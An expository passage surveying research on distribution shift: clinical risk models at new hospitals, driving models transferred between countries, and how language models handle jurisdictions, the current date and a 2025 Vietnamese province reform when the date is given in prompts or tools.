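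AUROC can also make moving a predictor look safer than it is. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organizers also scored predictions for usefulness, rewarding warnings given between 12 hours before sepsis began and 3 hours after. By that score, the models did worse at the new hospital than if they had made no predictions.

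An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how common the condition is. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports that at one outside site, a model flagged 76.1% of patients with kidney injury and correctly raised no alarm for 80.5% of the others. About 32% of its alarms were right, which implies that roughly 11% of the cases there were positive. With the same error rates and only 1% positive, about 4% of its alarms would be right. Updating the assumed frequency and the alarm threshold could reduce the number of false alarms, but it couldn't make the model better at predicting further ahead. At the same site, its AUROC fell from 0.864 for immediate predictions to 0.631 for predictions 72 hours ahead.

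Many clinical models have never been tested on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models in intensive care, found that 27 of 75 studies had done such a test, and only three had tested a model on patients followed forward in time.

### Driving on the other side of the road

Which side of the road people drive on seems like a clear example of a single fact. It has two possible values, everyone in a country agrees on it, and a driver who crosses a border can learn it from one sign.

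In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver to imitate 3,200 short recordings of traffic in Boston, then tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the nine-second test scenarios. The most common failure was leaving the road, which it did in 36% of scenarios. It collided in about 4%. Singapore's roads also have different shapes from Boston's, so giving the driver the correct side of the road would have prevented only some of these failures.

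The side of the road mattered for the driver trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. In one example, it kept left and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

The researchers then adapted the Boston driver without any recordings of people driving in Singapore. They gave a simulator Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and let copies of the driver control all the cars. Each copy gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty kept each copy's behaviour close to what it had learned from people in Boston. Training ran for a billion steps and took 72 hours on one graphics processor. The success rate was then between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version they chose. A driver trained to imitate 3,200 recordings from Singapore succeeded 55% of the time.

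The driver needed to practice on Singapore's map. When the researchers ran the same practice on Boston's map instead, the driver improved much less in Singapore. They could supply the new map as a file, but the driver still needed an enormous amount of practice to use it. All of this took place in simulation, so the driver didn't have to interpret camera images or control a real car. The lead author has a grant from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

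The results in *TerraZero* (2026) seem to contradict this. Its driver also learned by practising against copies of itself, but without any human recordings. A version that practised only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. The US-trained version drove on the left there without further training, apparently because it had learned to follow the lane directions on the map.

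The two systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause. But a system trained to copy drivers only in Boston has no reason to distinguish "keep right" from "follow the lane", because both rules produce the same driving there. If a system has learned to take the direction of travel from the map, the map works like a context index, but changing the map isn't enough for a system that has learned the habit of keeping right directly.

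One way to change the driving side is to flip all the training images horizontally, so that American traffic appears to drive on the left. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tested this on a steering model. Training on flipped images alone led the model to misinterpret the road, but flipping followed by further training worked much better. Flipping also reverses other details, such as the lettering on signs, and it can't add anything that American roads don't have.

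The difficulty also depends on the task. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a vision-language model on countries that drive on the right and tested it on countries that drive on the left. The model described scenes and judged positions about as well as before, but its ability to plan what to do next got worse by more.

### What developers report about real roads

Wayve, a British company, trains one model on driving data instead of writing separate rules for each country. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives the company's account of its move from Britain to the United States. Performance lagged without American data but improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of driving there, and another 400 hours brought a fortyfold improvement. The company collected all 500 hours in eight weeks. A model trained in both countries then performed three times better in Germany, before any local training,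 than the British-trained model had on arrival in America.

These gains are large, but they are on the company's own measure and don't show how often the car still made mistakes. Accounts of the final result also differ. EV Magazine reports that the system reached British levels of performance, while the text carried by Automotive World describes it only as "approaching UK-equivalent performance".

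The model also had to learn four-way stops, merging from short ramps and turning right at a red light. After stopping at a red light, a driver may turn right if the way is clear, unless a sign forbids it. A database could store that rule as a single entry. Wayve's approach has no such entry, and its model instead learned the behaviour from examples. Its pass rates on new situations rose as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours. Even with a database entry, a car would have to judge whether the way is clear.

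Wayve later took one model to 90 cities on three continents without retraining it for each city. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62% of the cities, but the company had no earlier data at all for only 14%, or about 13 cities. For another 47%, it had a little data from carmakers or other fleets. People supervised all the driving, so a completed trip doesn't show that the car could have completed it alone. The company now claims more than 500 cities, and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan says its training data comes from over 70 countries. At that scale, a new city may require little learning because the model has already learned from somewhere similar.

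There is little evidence on Wayve from outside the company. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028, and Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

Waymo prepares for each city more slowly. In London, local drivers covered tens of thousands of miles by hand before the cars began driving themselves with specialists behind the wheel, according to Waymo (2026). The company used those miles to train its system in a simulated London. Some of the preparation doesn't involve the driving model. Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, quotes Waymo's product chief on "multiple months of engagement" with the police and ambulance services. Waymo also needs a permit to carry passengers, however well its cars drive. In Tokyo, the opening date depends on government approval and further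 validation, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (2026).

### Naming the country whose law applies

Language models seem better able than steering models to use a single fact, because a user can write "under German law". Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CrossLex* with the laws of China, California and Germany. They wrote neutral descriptions of situations covering 55 legal issues and asked for the legal outcome of each. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

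The models had three tasks: answer for one stated jurisdiction, choose the option with the right combination of answers for all three jurisdictions, and match each jurisdiction to its answer from a pool of candidates. The table shows the percentage that some of the models got right.

| Model | One stated jurisdiction | Right combination | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
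| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 46.2 | 70.7 | 1.2 |

For the larger models in the table, naming one jurisdiction was nearly always enough. However, Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three language models agreed on its answer and on the supporting law, and legal experts then checked the remaining questions. The agreement requirement removed many questions that are hard for language models, so the scores near 100% probably overstate the models' ability.

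Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching task that models know the legal answers but confuse which country they belong to. For GPT-5.6, trouble with the task or the answer format seems at least as likely. It got China right in 47.6% of cases, California in 46.6%, Germany in 50.7%, and all three in 43.7%. If those percentages cover the same questions, it got all three wrong more than 40% of the time, whereas a model that sometimes swapped two countries would still get the third right. GPT-5.6's low scores are also odd because GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the same company, was one of the three models that had to agree on the questions. Llama's scores, from 42.4% for China to 77.8% for California, fit the idea of mixed-up countries better.

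Naming a jurisdiction doesn't give a model knowledge of its law. With one stated jurisdiction, Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, got 89.3% right for China, 53.7% for California and 37.8% for Germany. The instruction was equally clear each time, but the model had learned much less German law. For the same reason, *Place Matters* (2025) warns that how well a model knows a law in one place doesn't indicate how well it knows the corresponding law elsewhere.

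Models were also much worse at citing the law than at choosing an answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing citations, the best score for a single jurisdiction was 67.9. A search tool for legal texts only slightly improved scores that required both a correct answer and correct citations. Training small models further on examples from the test's training set helped substantially.

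People often don't name a jurisdiction. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, in English and Chinese, about topics such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed the United States, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed the same tendency.

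Without that instruction, models more often compared countries or kept to general principles, especially in English. American models assumed the United States in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts and China in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese ones. The prompts were short phrases, and someone with a real problem would usually reveal more. Even so, a Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance could get a fluent account of China's rules.

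Knowing the user's country can prevent this error. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask where the user is, or begin by naming the country its answer covers. An operator who already knows the country can put it in the system prompt. For the delivery assistant, "the customer is in Vietnam" excludes every other country's postal rules, but Vietnam's provinces changed during 2025, so the assistant also needs the date.

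## How a language model represents the current date

If a language model stored an estimate of the current year separately from its other knowledge, as a robot's program stores the robot's position separately from its map, correcting that estimate might be enough to update the answers that depend on the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate by measuring the year that models assume in two ways. The two measurements often agreed, but changing one usually did not change the other.

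### Two measures of the current year

The first measure uses verb tense. Someone writing today would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2060 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models "In [year] there" for many years and compared the probabilities of these possible next words. A model's *associative year* is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were". The present tense counts with the future because it can also describe future events, as in "In 2030 there is an election scheduled".

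The *declarative year* is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers measured it by averaging the years in the model's answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

In 13 *base models*, which have not yet been fine-tuned to answer questions, the associative year differed from the year of the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was too early in eight and too late in one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although the associative year for OLMo2-7B was then five years too late.

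An older method, by Cheng and colleagues, compares versions of the same texts from different months and finds the month whose versions a model predicts best. Its estimates differed from the official cutoffs by 2.71 years on average. Some of that difference may be real, because training data that end in December 2023 may consist largely of older copies of web pages, which the method is meant to detect.

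### Where the two years come from

OLMo2 is a family of models with public training data, so the researchers could compare the models with the text they learned from. The developers trained the models first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Between the two stages, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-weight model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-weight model.

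The researchers also counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the same data. The associative year calculated from those counts was 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

The smaller OLMo2 model began to state a consistent year only after fine-tuning. Before that, the years it gave averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the examples.

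To find the cause, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. They removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of them. The model still gave one year for every prompt, but that year was now 2021. They then kept all the examples and added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. When the constant was 200, the model answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions seems to make the model settle on one year, while the years in the examples largely determine which one.

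### Following the year through the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token, modifies it and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can copy part of the activations from one prompt into another and see whether the output changes. If they copy the part that represents the year from "In 2040 there" into "In 1960 there", the model should continue the second prompt with "will".

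In the larger OLMo2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues reliably changed the tense across layers 4 to 22 by copying only one number, a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the year, from one prompt to another. When they copied a randomly chosen weighted sum instead, the tense came out as intended in only 14% of cases, all of which were cases where both prompts called for the same tense.

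Copying from sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", where 1789 is not a date, worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers but much less often in later ones. The early layers therefore seem to represent the number itself, and only the later ones treat it as a year.

The experiment shows that the model gets the tense from the year in the sentence, much as it might get a capital city from the name of a country. It did not identify a separate number for the current year that somebody could reset. A program with a clock would compare the year in the sentence with the current year, so changing its clock from 2023 to 2026 would change the tense for every year in between.

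The researchers needed another method for the declarative year, because a question such as "What is the current year?" contains no year to copy. They switched off parts of the model, at one token and in five layers at a time, and measured how much its preference for a decade changed. The parts that mattered differed between "What is the current year?", "Current year:" and two similar prompts about today's date. Often the most influential token was the first in the prompt, even if it had nothing to do with time. When they used this method on the tense task, the year in the sentence had a large effect.

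They conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism. It may have one that this method cannot detect, and they traced it in only one model. But if the two years do depend on different parts of the model, changing one could easily leave the other unchanged.

### Trying to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change both years in the smaller OLMo2 model. They stated a new year in the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on examples with shifted years, and edited its weights directly.

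They tested the system prompt with 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. One version of the model had seen "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt during fine-tuning. When the prompt named a different year, this version gave the correct declarative year for 94.6% of the targets, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training. Its associative year matched only 1.7% of the targets. (A table in the same paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.)

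The table shows the results for eight targets. Each cell gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted examples | Edit for the declarative year | Edit for the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
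| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Training on shifted examples moved the associative year exactly to its target in only one of eight models, but it came within a year of the 2041 target and within eight years of the 2058 target. It never moved the year earlier than 2020, which may be because the original training data contain many sentences that describe 1988 or 2005 in the past tense and very few about 2041 in any tense. However, across all years from 1900 to 2250, verb tenses fitted their targets worse in the 2041 and 2058 models than in the other six.

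Each edit to the weights changed the year it targeted and barely changed the other. No model received both edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether applying both would give a model one consistent year.

The 1.7% figure, six of 351 targets, may understate how useful prompting is in practice. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever target the prompt gave, so all six matches must be among the 12 targets in that range. Operators rarely need a model to act as if it is 1988 or 2223. They usually need to move its date forward by a year or two, and the test includes too few targets of that kind to show clearly whether prompting works.

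Results also varied among other models. With the year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B gave the right declarative year every time, and its associative year matched 53.3% of the targets, the best result of any model. Qwen3.5-9B also gave the right declarative year every time, but its associative year matched only 1.1% of the targets. Larger models weren't consistently better, though. In Gemma3-4B, prompting worked more often for the associative year (39.9%) than for the declarative year (23.1%), so the declarative year isn't always easier to change.

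### Word statistics or a belief about the present

Even a table of word counts, which has no beliefs about the current year, has an associative year. A language model's associative year may therefore reflect only which verbs tend to follow which years in its training data.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar switch in tense with other wordings, such as "In [year], with his credit card, he", and with a much longer list of verbs. The switch therefore isn't peculiar to one phrase, but it could still come from word statistics, because people write about past years in the past tense in all sorts of sentences.

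Two other tests avoided naming a year. The first named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' training cutoff. If a model combined the event's date with an estimate of the current date, it should switch to the present or future tense for events around and after the cutoff. The OLMo2 models mostly used the past tense for every event, including future ones.

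In the second, the researchers asked models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for 4% of the prompts and an older answer for 81%. Fine-tuned models gave the current answer for 25% and declined to answer 54%.

The researchers conclude that verb tense is a more reliable way to find a model's current year than its knowledge of events. But the same results suggest that the associative year has little connection to the rest of the model's knowledge. A belief about the present, like that of Perry's professor, should affect the year a model gives, the tense it uses and the Olympics it names as most recent, but in OLMo2 these don't change together.

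Word statistics alone cannot explain how Qwen3.5-27B matched 187 different target years, because they would give the same verbs whatever the system prompt said. The model must have used the year in the prompt to choose the tense for another year. Some models can apparently compare two years in this way, although not reliably.

### Training with the date as an input

Another approach is to give a model the date during training, so that it learns to use the date as a context index. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained a model called T5 to fill in missing words in news articles from 2010 to 2018. They put the year of publication before each text, for example "year: 2014". The model then learned to estimate

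*P*(*y* | *x*, *t*)

where *x* is the text with a gap, *y* is the missing words and *t* is the year. Changing the year in front of the same sentence should then produce the answer for a different period.

They compared this model with one trained on the same articles without the years, and with nine models, each specialized in one year. The test had 50,310 questions about facts that change, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

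| Training | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| All years, no year given | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years, with the year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Adding the year helped only slightly. The model trained without years often gave whichever answer was more prominent in the news. When asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, it answered Prime Minister, while the model trained with years correctly answered Home Secretary.

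None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. Putting "year: 2020" in front of a question improved the model's answers only for facts that were still true. The dated table for Thuận Giao has the same limit.

The years did make the model easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues continued its training on a mixture of half new articles, from 2019, and half old ones. After 10,000 steps, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on all the years for 300,000 steps. It forgot very little about the earlier period, whereas the model without years got worse on old facts as it learned new ones. This is probably because the year lets the model learn a new answer without replacing the old one.

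A year is too coarse for the Vietnamese reform, because "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương" and "Thuận Giao is in Ho Chi Minh City" would both appear after "year: 2025". Adding the month would help, but an article published in May 2025 may describe the provinces that will exist in July. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that an article's date isn't always the date of the facts in it. *BiTimeBERT* (2022) therefore used both the publication date and the dates mentioned in the text. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes related training tasks, such as working out when a document was written.

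*TiMoE* (2025) uses the date more directly, to select among several language models, called experts, that were trained on data from different periods. For a question about a given date, the program switches off every expert trained on later data. Those experts then can't supply facts from after that date, but the remaining ones can still give outdated answers. On a test of questions about changing facts, the best versions scored about 3% higher than ordinary models of similar size that had the date in the prompt.

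### Years and eras as directions

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, put the date into the weights instead. They fine-tuned copies of T5 on text from different years and subtracted the original weights from each copy:

*τ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ − *θ*₀

A model has original weights *θ*₀ and, after training on text from period *t*, weights *θ*ₜ. The difference, *τ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ − *θ*₀, is a *time vector*. Adding it to the original weights makes the model better at handling text from that period.

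Vectors from nearby years were more alike than vectors from distant ones, so the researchers tried averaging them. When identifying political affiliation in text from the years between 2015 and 2020, a model trained on 2015 text scored 0.689 and one trained on 2020 text scored 0.697. Averaging their two vectors raised the score to 0.777 without further training. Models trained on text from the same year as the test text scored 0.834. Averaging helped much less with predicting the words in news articles.

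"Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models" describes using time vectors to update a model for a later year without labelled examples from that year. The researchers started with the weight changes from training a model on labelled examples from 2015. They added the difference between the weight changes from training on unlabelled text from the later year and from 2015, and scaled each part. This often improved the results, but they tried hundreds of scaling combinations and reported the best for each year. They were surprised to find that scaling the original 2015 vector alone could also improve performance on future years, so some of the gain may have little to do with time.

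Time vectors need text from the later period, so they cannot anticipate a reform. They also seem better suited to gradual changes in language than to facts that switch on one date. For example, Thuận Giao changed province between June and July 2025, so a model averaged from those two months has no correct intermediate answer to give. Nylund and colleagues tested tasks such as summarizing news and predicting text, which don't show whether an averaged model answers questions about individual facts correctly.

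In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) change a model's activations while it is writing, without changing its weights. They had models perform the same tasks as if they were in different historical eras and averaged the activations for each era. They subtract the modern average from an era's average to get a direction for that era, then add this direction to the activations in later conversations. Some versions of the method also use real historical texts or draw a smooth curve through the eras.

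With the direction for Early Modern English, a model asked how to live a good life began its answer with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The models' knowledge changed less completely than their style. Even with the best method for each model, between 19% and 30% of the people, things and events they mentioned came from after the intended era. When the researchers removed the old-fashioned style from the direction for the oldest era, more modern references appeared. The direction therefore partly represents writing style, and the model's use of period knowledge depends on that part.

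This method is also far too coarse for a delivery assistant. Its eras last centuries, and the modern English one runs from 1700 to the present. An and colleagues warn that the smooth curve may miss abrupt changes and individual events.

### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model without a reliable current date could still detect that a question concerns a period later than its training data, but only if it has some indication of when the data end.

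Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated training cutoffs from 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. They chose events that were hard to predict, told each model to write "I don't know" if necessary, and looked for dates after which its answers suddenly got worse. Grok-4's answers got worse for events after late 2024, in line with the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. When they asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023.

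GPT-OSS-120B's answers got worse for events after September 2023, although the researchers give the developer's stated cutoff as July 2024. The model gave its own cutoff as September 2021. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it to be very cautious about the extent of its knowledge, but it declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023. The fine-tuning experiments on OLMo2 suggest that the model may instead have learned an old date from its fine-tuning examples.

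A model's knowledge sometimes has more than one boundary. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events after February 2023, and to 0.05 for events after December 2024. The developer's stated cutoff, January 2025, is close to the second drop but does not reflect the first. Refusals make these boundaries harder to estimate, because a model may decline to answer a question about a recent event that it did see in training. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third.

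In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what models could answer with what they claimed to know. The study used American financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation and share prices. In one task, a model chose the correct value from a short list. In another, it also chose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value" followed by a guess.

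GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the scored facts, where guessing would give about 27%, but answered that it knew only 38% of all the facts. When it answered that it didn't know a value, it had still chosen the right one 61% of the time in the first task. The gap between how often it was right and how often it claimed to know was largest for share prices, at 59% and 5%. Some of this may come from the format, since recognizing a share's closing price in a list is easier than recalling it. Even so, an "I don't know" from GPT-5 was not good evidence that the fact was missing from its training.

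GPT-5 was much better than Llama-3.3-70B at locating the overall boundary of its knowledge. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both fell after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but its claims to know values continued until early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues put the cutoff of the same Llama model at October 2023, more than two years later than Qian and colleagues did. The two tests probably measure different things, because many articles repeat a major news story, while a monthly exchange rate may appear in only a few. A model can therefore correctly name the winner of a 2023 election but fail to give the price of oil for the same month. Neither result would show whether the delivery assistant's model had learned Thuận Giao's new province.

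### Models that dispute the date

Models sometimes reject the correct date when a user gives it to them. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. Two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison asked Nano Banana, an image model from Google, about events in December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although its documented training cutoff was June 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite both posts as examples of a mistaken sense of the current time, but these individual reports don't show how often this happens.

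Karpathy's model had evidence of the date but explained it away. The model in Willison's case made a different error by placing the present before the end of its own training data. Learning the current year from older examples could explain this error, but missing a fact about December 2024 would not.

Even a model that can state its exact cutoff would be wrong to give it as today's date. Pęzik and colleagues report that Grok-4 came out in August 2025, nine months after its stated cutoff. People also keep using a model long after its release. A model with no other information should therefore guess a date later than its cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues count a model as accurate when the year it gives matches its cutoff. That makes sense for finding out when the training data end, but a user asking for today's date needs a later answer.

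## Giving a language model the date in its prompt

Software can read a clock and write the date into every prompt, so an operator doesn't have to rely on the model's guess. For the delivery assistant, the sentence "Today is 2 July 2025" could serve as a context index, provided the model uses it to choose between the old provinces and the new ones. Phan and Nguyen tested this on the Vietnamese reform and found that many models that had learned the new provinces still answered with the old ones, even with the current date in the system prompt.

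### A test with old and new answers

Phan and Nguyen produced 7,995 questions by filling fixed sentence patterns with names from their table of old and new wards, so no language model wrote the questions or decided the answers. They also compared the official table with a mapping from a separate source, and the two agreed on 10,564 of the official table's 10,565 pairs.

Where the reform changed an answer, the test nearly always stores both the old and new answers, so that graders can tell an outdated answer from one that was never right. The questions about wards fall into four groups, depending on whether the province changed and whether the ward did. Wards such as Mù Cả, where neither changed, serve as controls.

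The controls matter because a model can score well on unchanged wards without knowing about the reform. Seven small models that had not learned of it answered 73–91% of the questions about wholly unchanged wards correctly, but at most 1% of those about wards where both the ward and the province had changed. Even the high scores don't show much knowledge of geography, because a control question names the place it asks about, and a model can often answer correctly by repeating the name.

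The main experiment used smaller sets of short questions. One asks which province Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is in, and the answer since the reform is Ho Chi Minh City. Each question came in three versions:

- the plain question
- the question after "As of" and a month later than the reform
- the question after "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units"

Phan and Nguyen tested whether models knew about the reform by asking about a set of wards from provinces whose names had disappeared. A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of the wards when the question mentioned the reorganization. Twenty of 67 models passed. Two more would have passed but returned too many empty answers to count, so the true number may be higher. Of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran themselves rather than accessed over the internet, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B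 passed.

### Knowing about the reform without using it

When the questions mentioned neither a date nor the reform, 14 of the 20 models that knew about the reform named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. The other six ranged from 24% for GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer, whose chat template supplies the date. Six models named only the new province every time when the question included a date, and eight did when it mentioned the reform. Each model's weights were the same for all three versions of the questions, so these models had learned the new provinces but did not use them by default.

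A date did not help every model this much. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province alone for 20% of the wards when the prompt included a date, and for 78% when it named the reform. But naming the reform can also help a model guess. MiniMax-M3, which did not count as knowing about the reform, went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned it, perhaps by picking a plausible neighbour for each province to merge with. MiniMax-M3 and two other models that improved this way scored at most 8% with only a date. A date is the fairer test because it doesn't reveal that anything has changed.

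Some models look worse than they are when an answer counts as correct only if it names the new province alone. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2% on the plain questions, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. A customer who read the whole answer would learn of the merger, but a program that copied the first province onto a parcel label would get it wrong. Answers with both names were rare outside the Claude family. Most models gave the old province with no sign that it was out of date.

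Someone could also reasonably read the plain question as asking about the old map, because it names a district and often a province that no longer exist. When Phan and Nguyen left out the province, 19 of the 20 models still scored at most 11%, although the questions still named the abolished district. They then asked about wards by their new names, as in "Which province is Thuận Giao ward in?", which mentions no abolished place.

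For 120 ward names in use both before and after the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. But when the question contained an old ward and district, both models gave only the old province 85–96% of the time. The question's wording seems to determine which period these two models answer for, but this doesn't seem true of DeepSeek. Their better results on the shared names would help a delivery company little, because its customers keep typing old addresses.

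### From provinces to wards

Without a date in the prompt, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could name the new province for all 29 old provinces whose names had disappeared. Yet GPT-6 was among the models that gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. It seems to have learned about the merger without updating the provinces it associates with individual wards, such as Bình Dương for Thuận Giao.

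The models knew much less about the new wards. When the question mentioned the reform and asked which ward now covers an old one, Opus 5.5 was right 65% of the time, Fable 5.1 46% and GPT-6 40%. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer gave the correct new province for 68–84% of wards from the vanished provinces, but they gave the correct new ward for at most 4% of those whose name changed. These figures may understate some models' knowledge, because empty answers counted as wrong and up to 45% of Fable 5.1's answers were empty.

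The gap is expected, because a model that has learned that Bình Dương merged into Ho Chi Minh City can work out the new province of every ward in Bình Dương. It can't work out from the merger that Bến Nghé became part of a ward called Sài Gòn, which was a separate decision. A date in the prompt can help a model choose between the old and new answers only if it has learned both.

### Where to put the date

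After seeing the main results, Phan and Nguyen compared different positions for the date. Their questions covered 80 wards and did not mention the old province. Some of the models can write intermediate text, called *reasoning*, before they answer, so the comparison covers runs with and without it. The table shows how often the answers gave only the old province.

| Date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
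|---|---|---|
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of …" in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the best model in both positions, with 19% for the system prompt and 1% for the question. Muse-Glimmer was the exception in the last cell, at 31%.

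The two rows differ in wording as well as position, so Phan and Nguyen also swapped the wordings. When the models answered without reasoning, moving the sentence "Today is …" from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight. An instruction in the system prompt to answer "as of" the date helped only three, and GPT-5.6-Terra did slightly worse with it. Position therefore seems to matter independently of wording.

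Turning on reasoning does not fix outdated answers by itself. On the plain questions, it lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 51% to 9%, largely because the model began naming both provinces with the old one first. When the question included a date, reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score from 20% to 94%. Counting only the answers that name the old province alone can also miss a problem. With reasoning on and today's date in the system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96% of its answers, nearly always with the old one first.

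A date placed before the user's message did change which province Muse-Glimmer named. When Phan and Nguyen removed the part of its chat template that states the training cutoff and today's date, its share of correct answers fell from 55% to 9%. When that part contained a date before the reform, 99% of its answers gave only the old province. An operator who changed the template for some other reason could easily undo the update without noticing.

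An assistant may also need the old provinces, for example to fill in a form about a sale in January 2025. When the question included "As of January 2025", nine of 11 models gave only the old province, the correct answer, at least 88% of the time. GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so only 45–46% of the time. An earlier date therefore works less reliably than the current one.

### A clock that the model doesn't consult

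Instead of writing the date into the prompt, an operator can give the model a tool that returns it. This looks more like the database program that reads a clock, but the model has to decide to call the tool. Without reasoning, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

Models often gave outdated answers even when they had the date. When Phan and Nguyen put the tool's result into the conversation, or gave the date in an earlier message, 69–99% of the answers still named only the old province. GPT-6-Luna mostly applied the date it fetched when it had both reasoning and an instruction to call the tool, but 29% of its answers still named only the old province.

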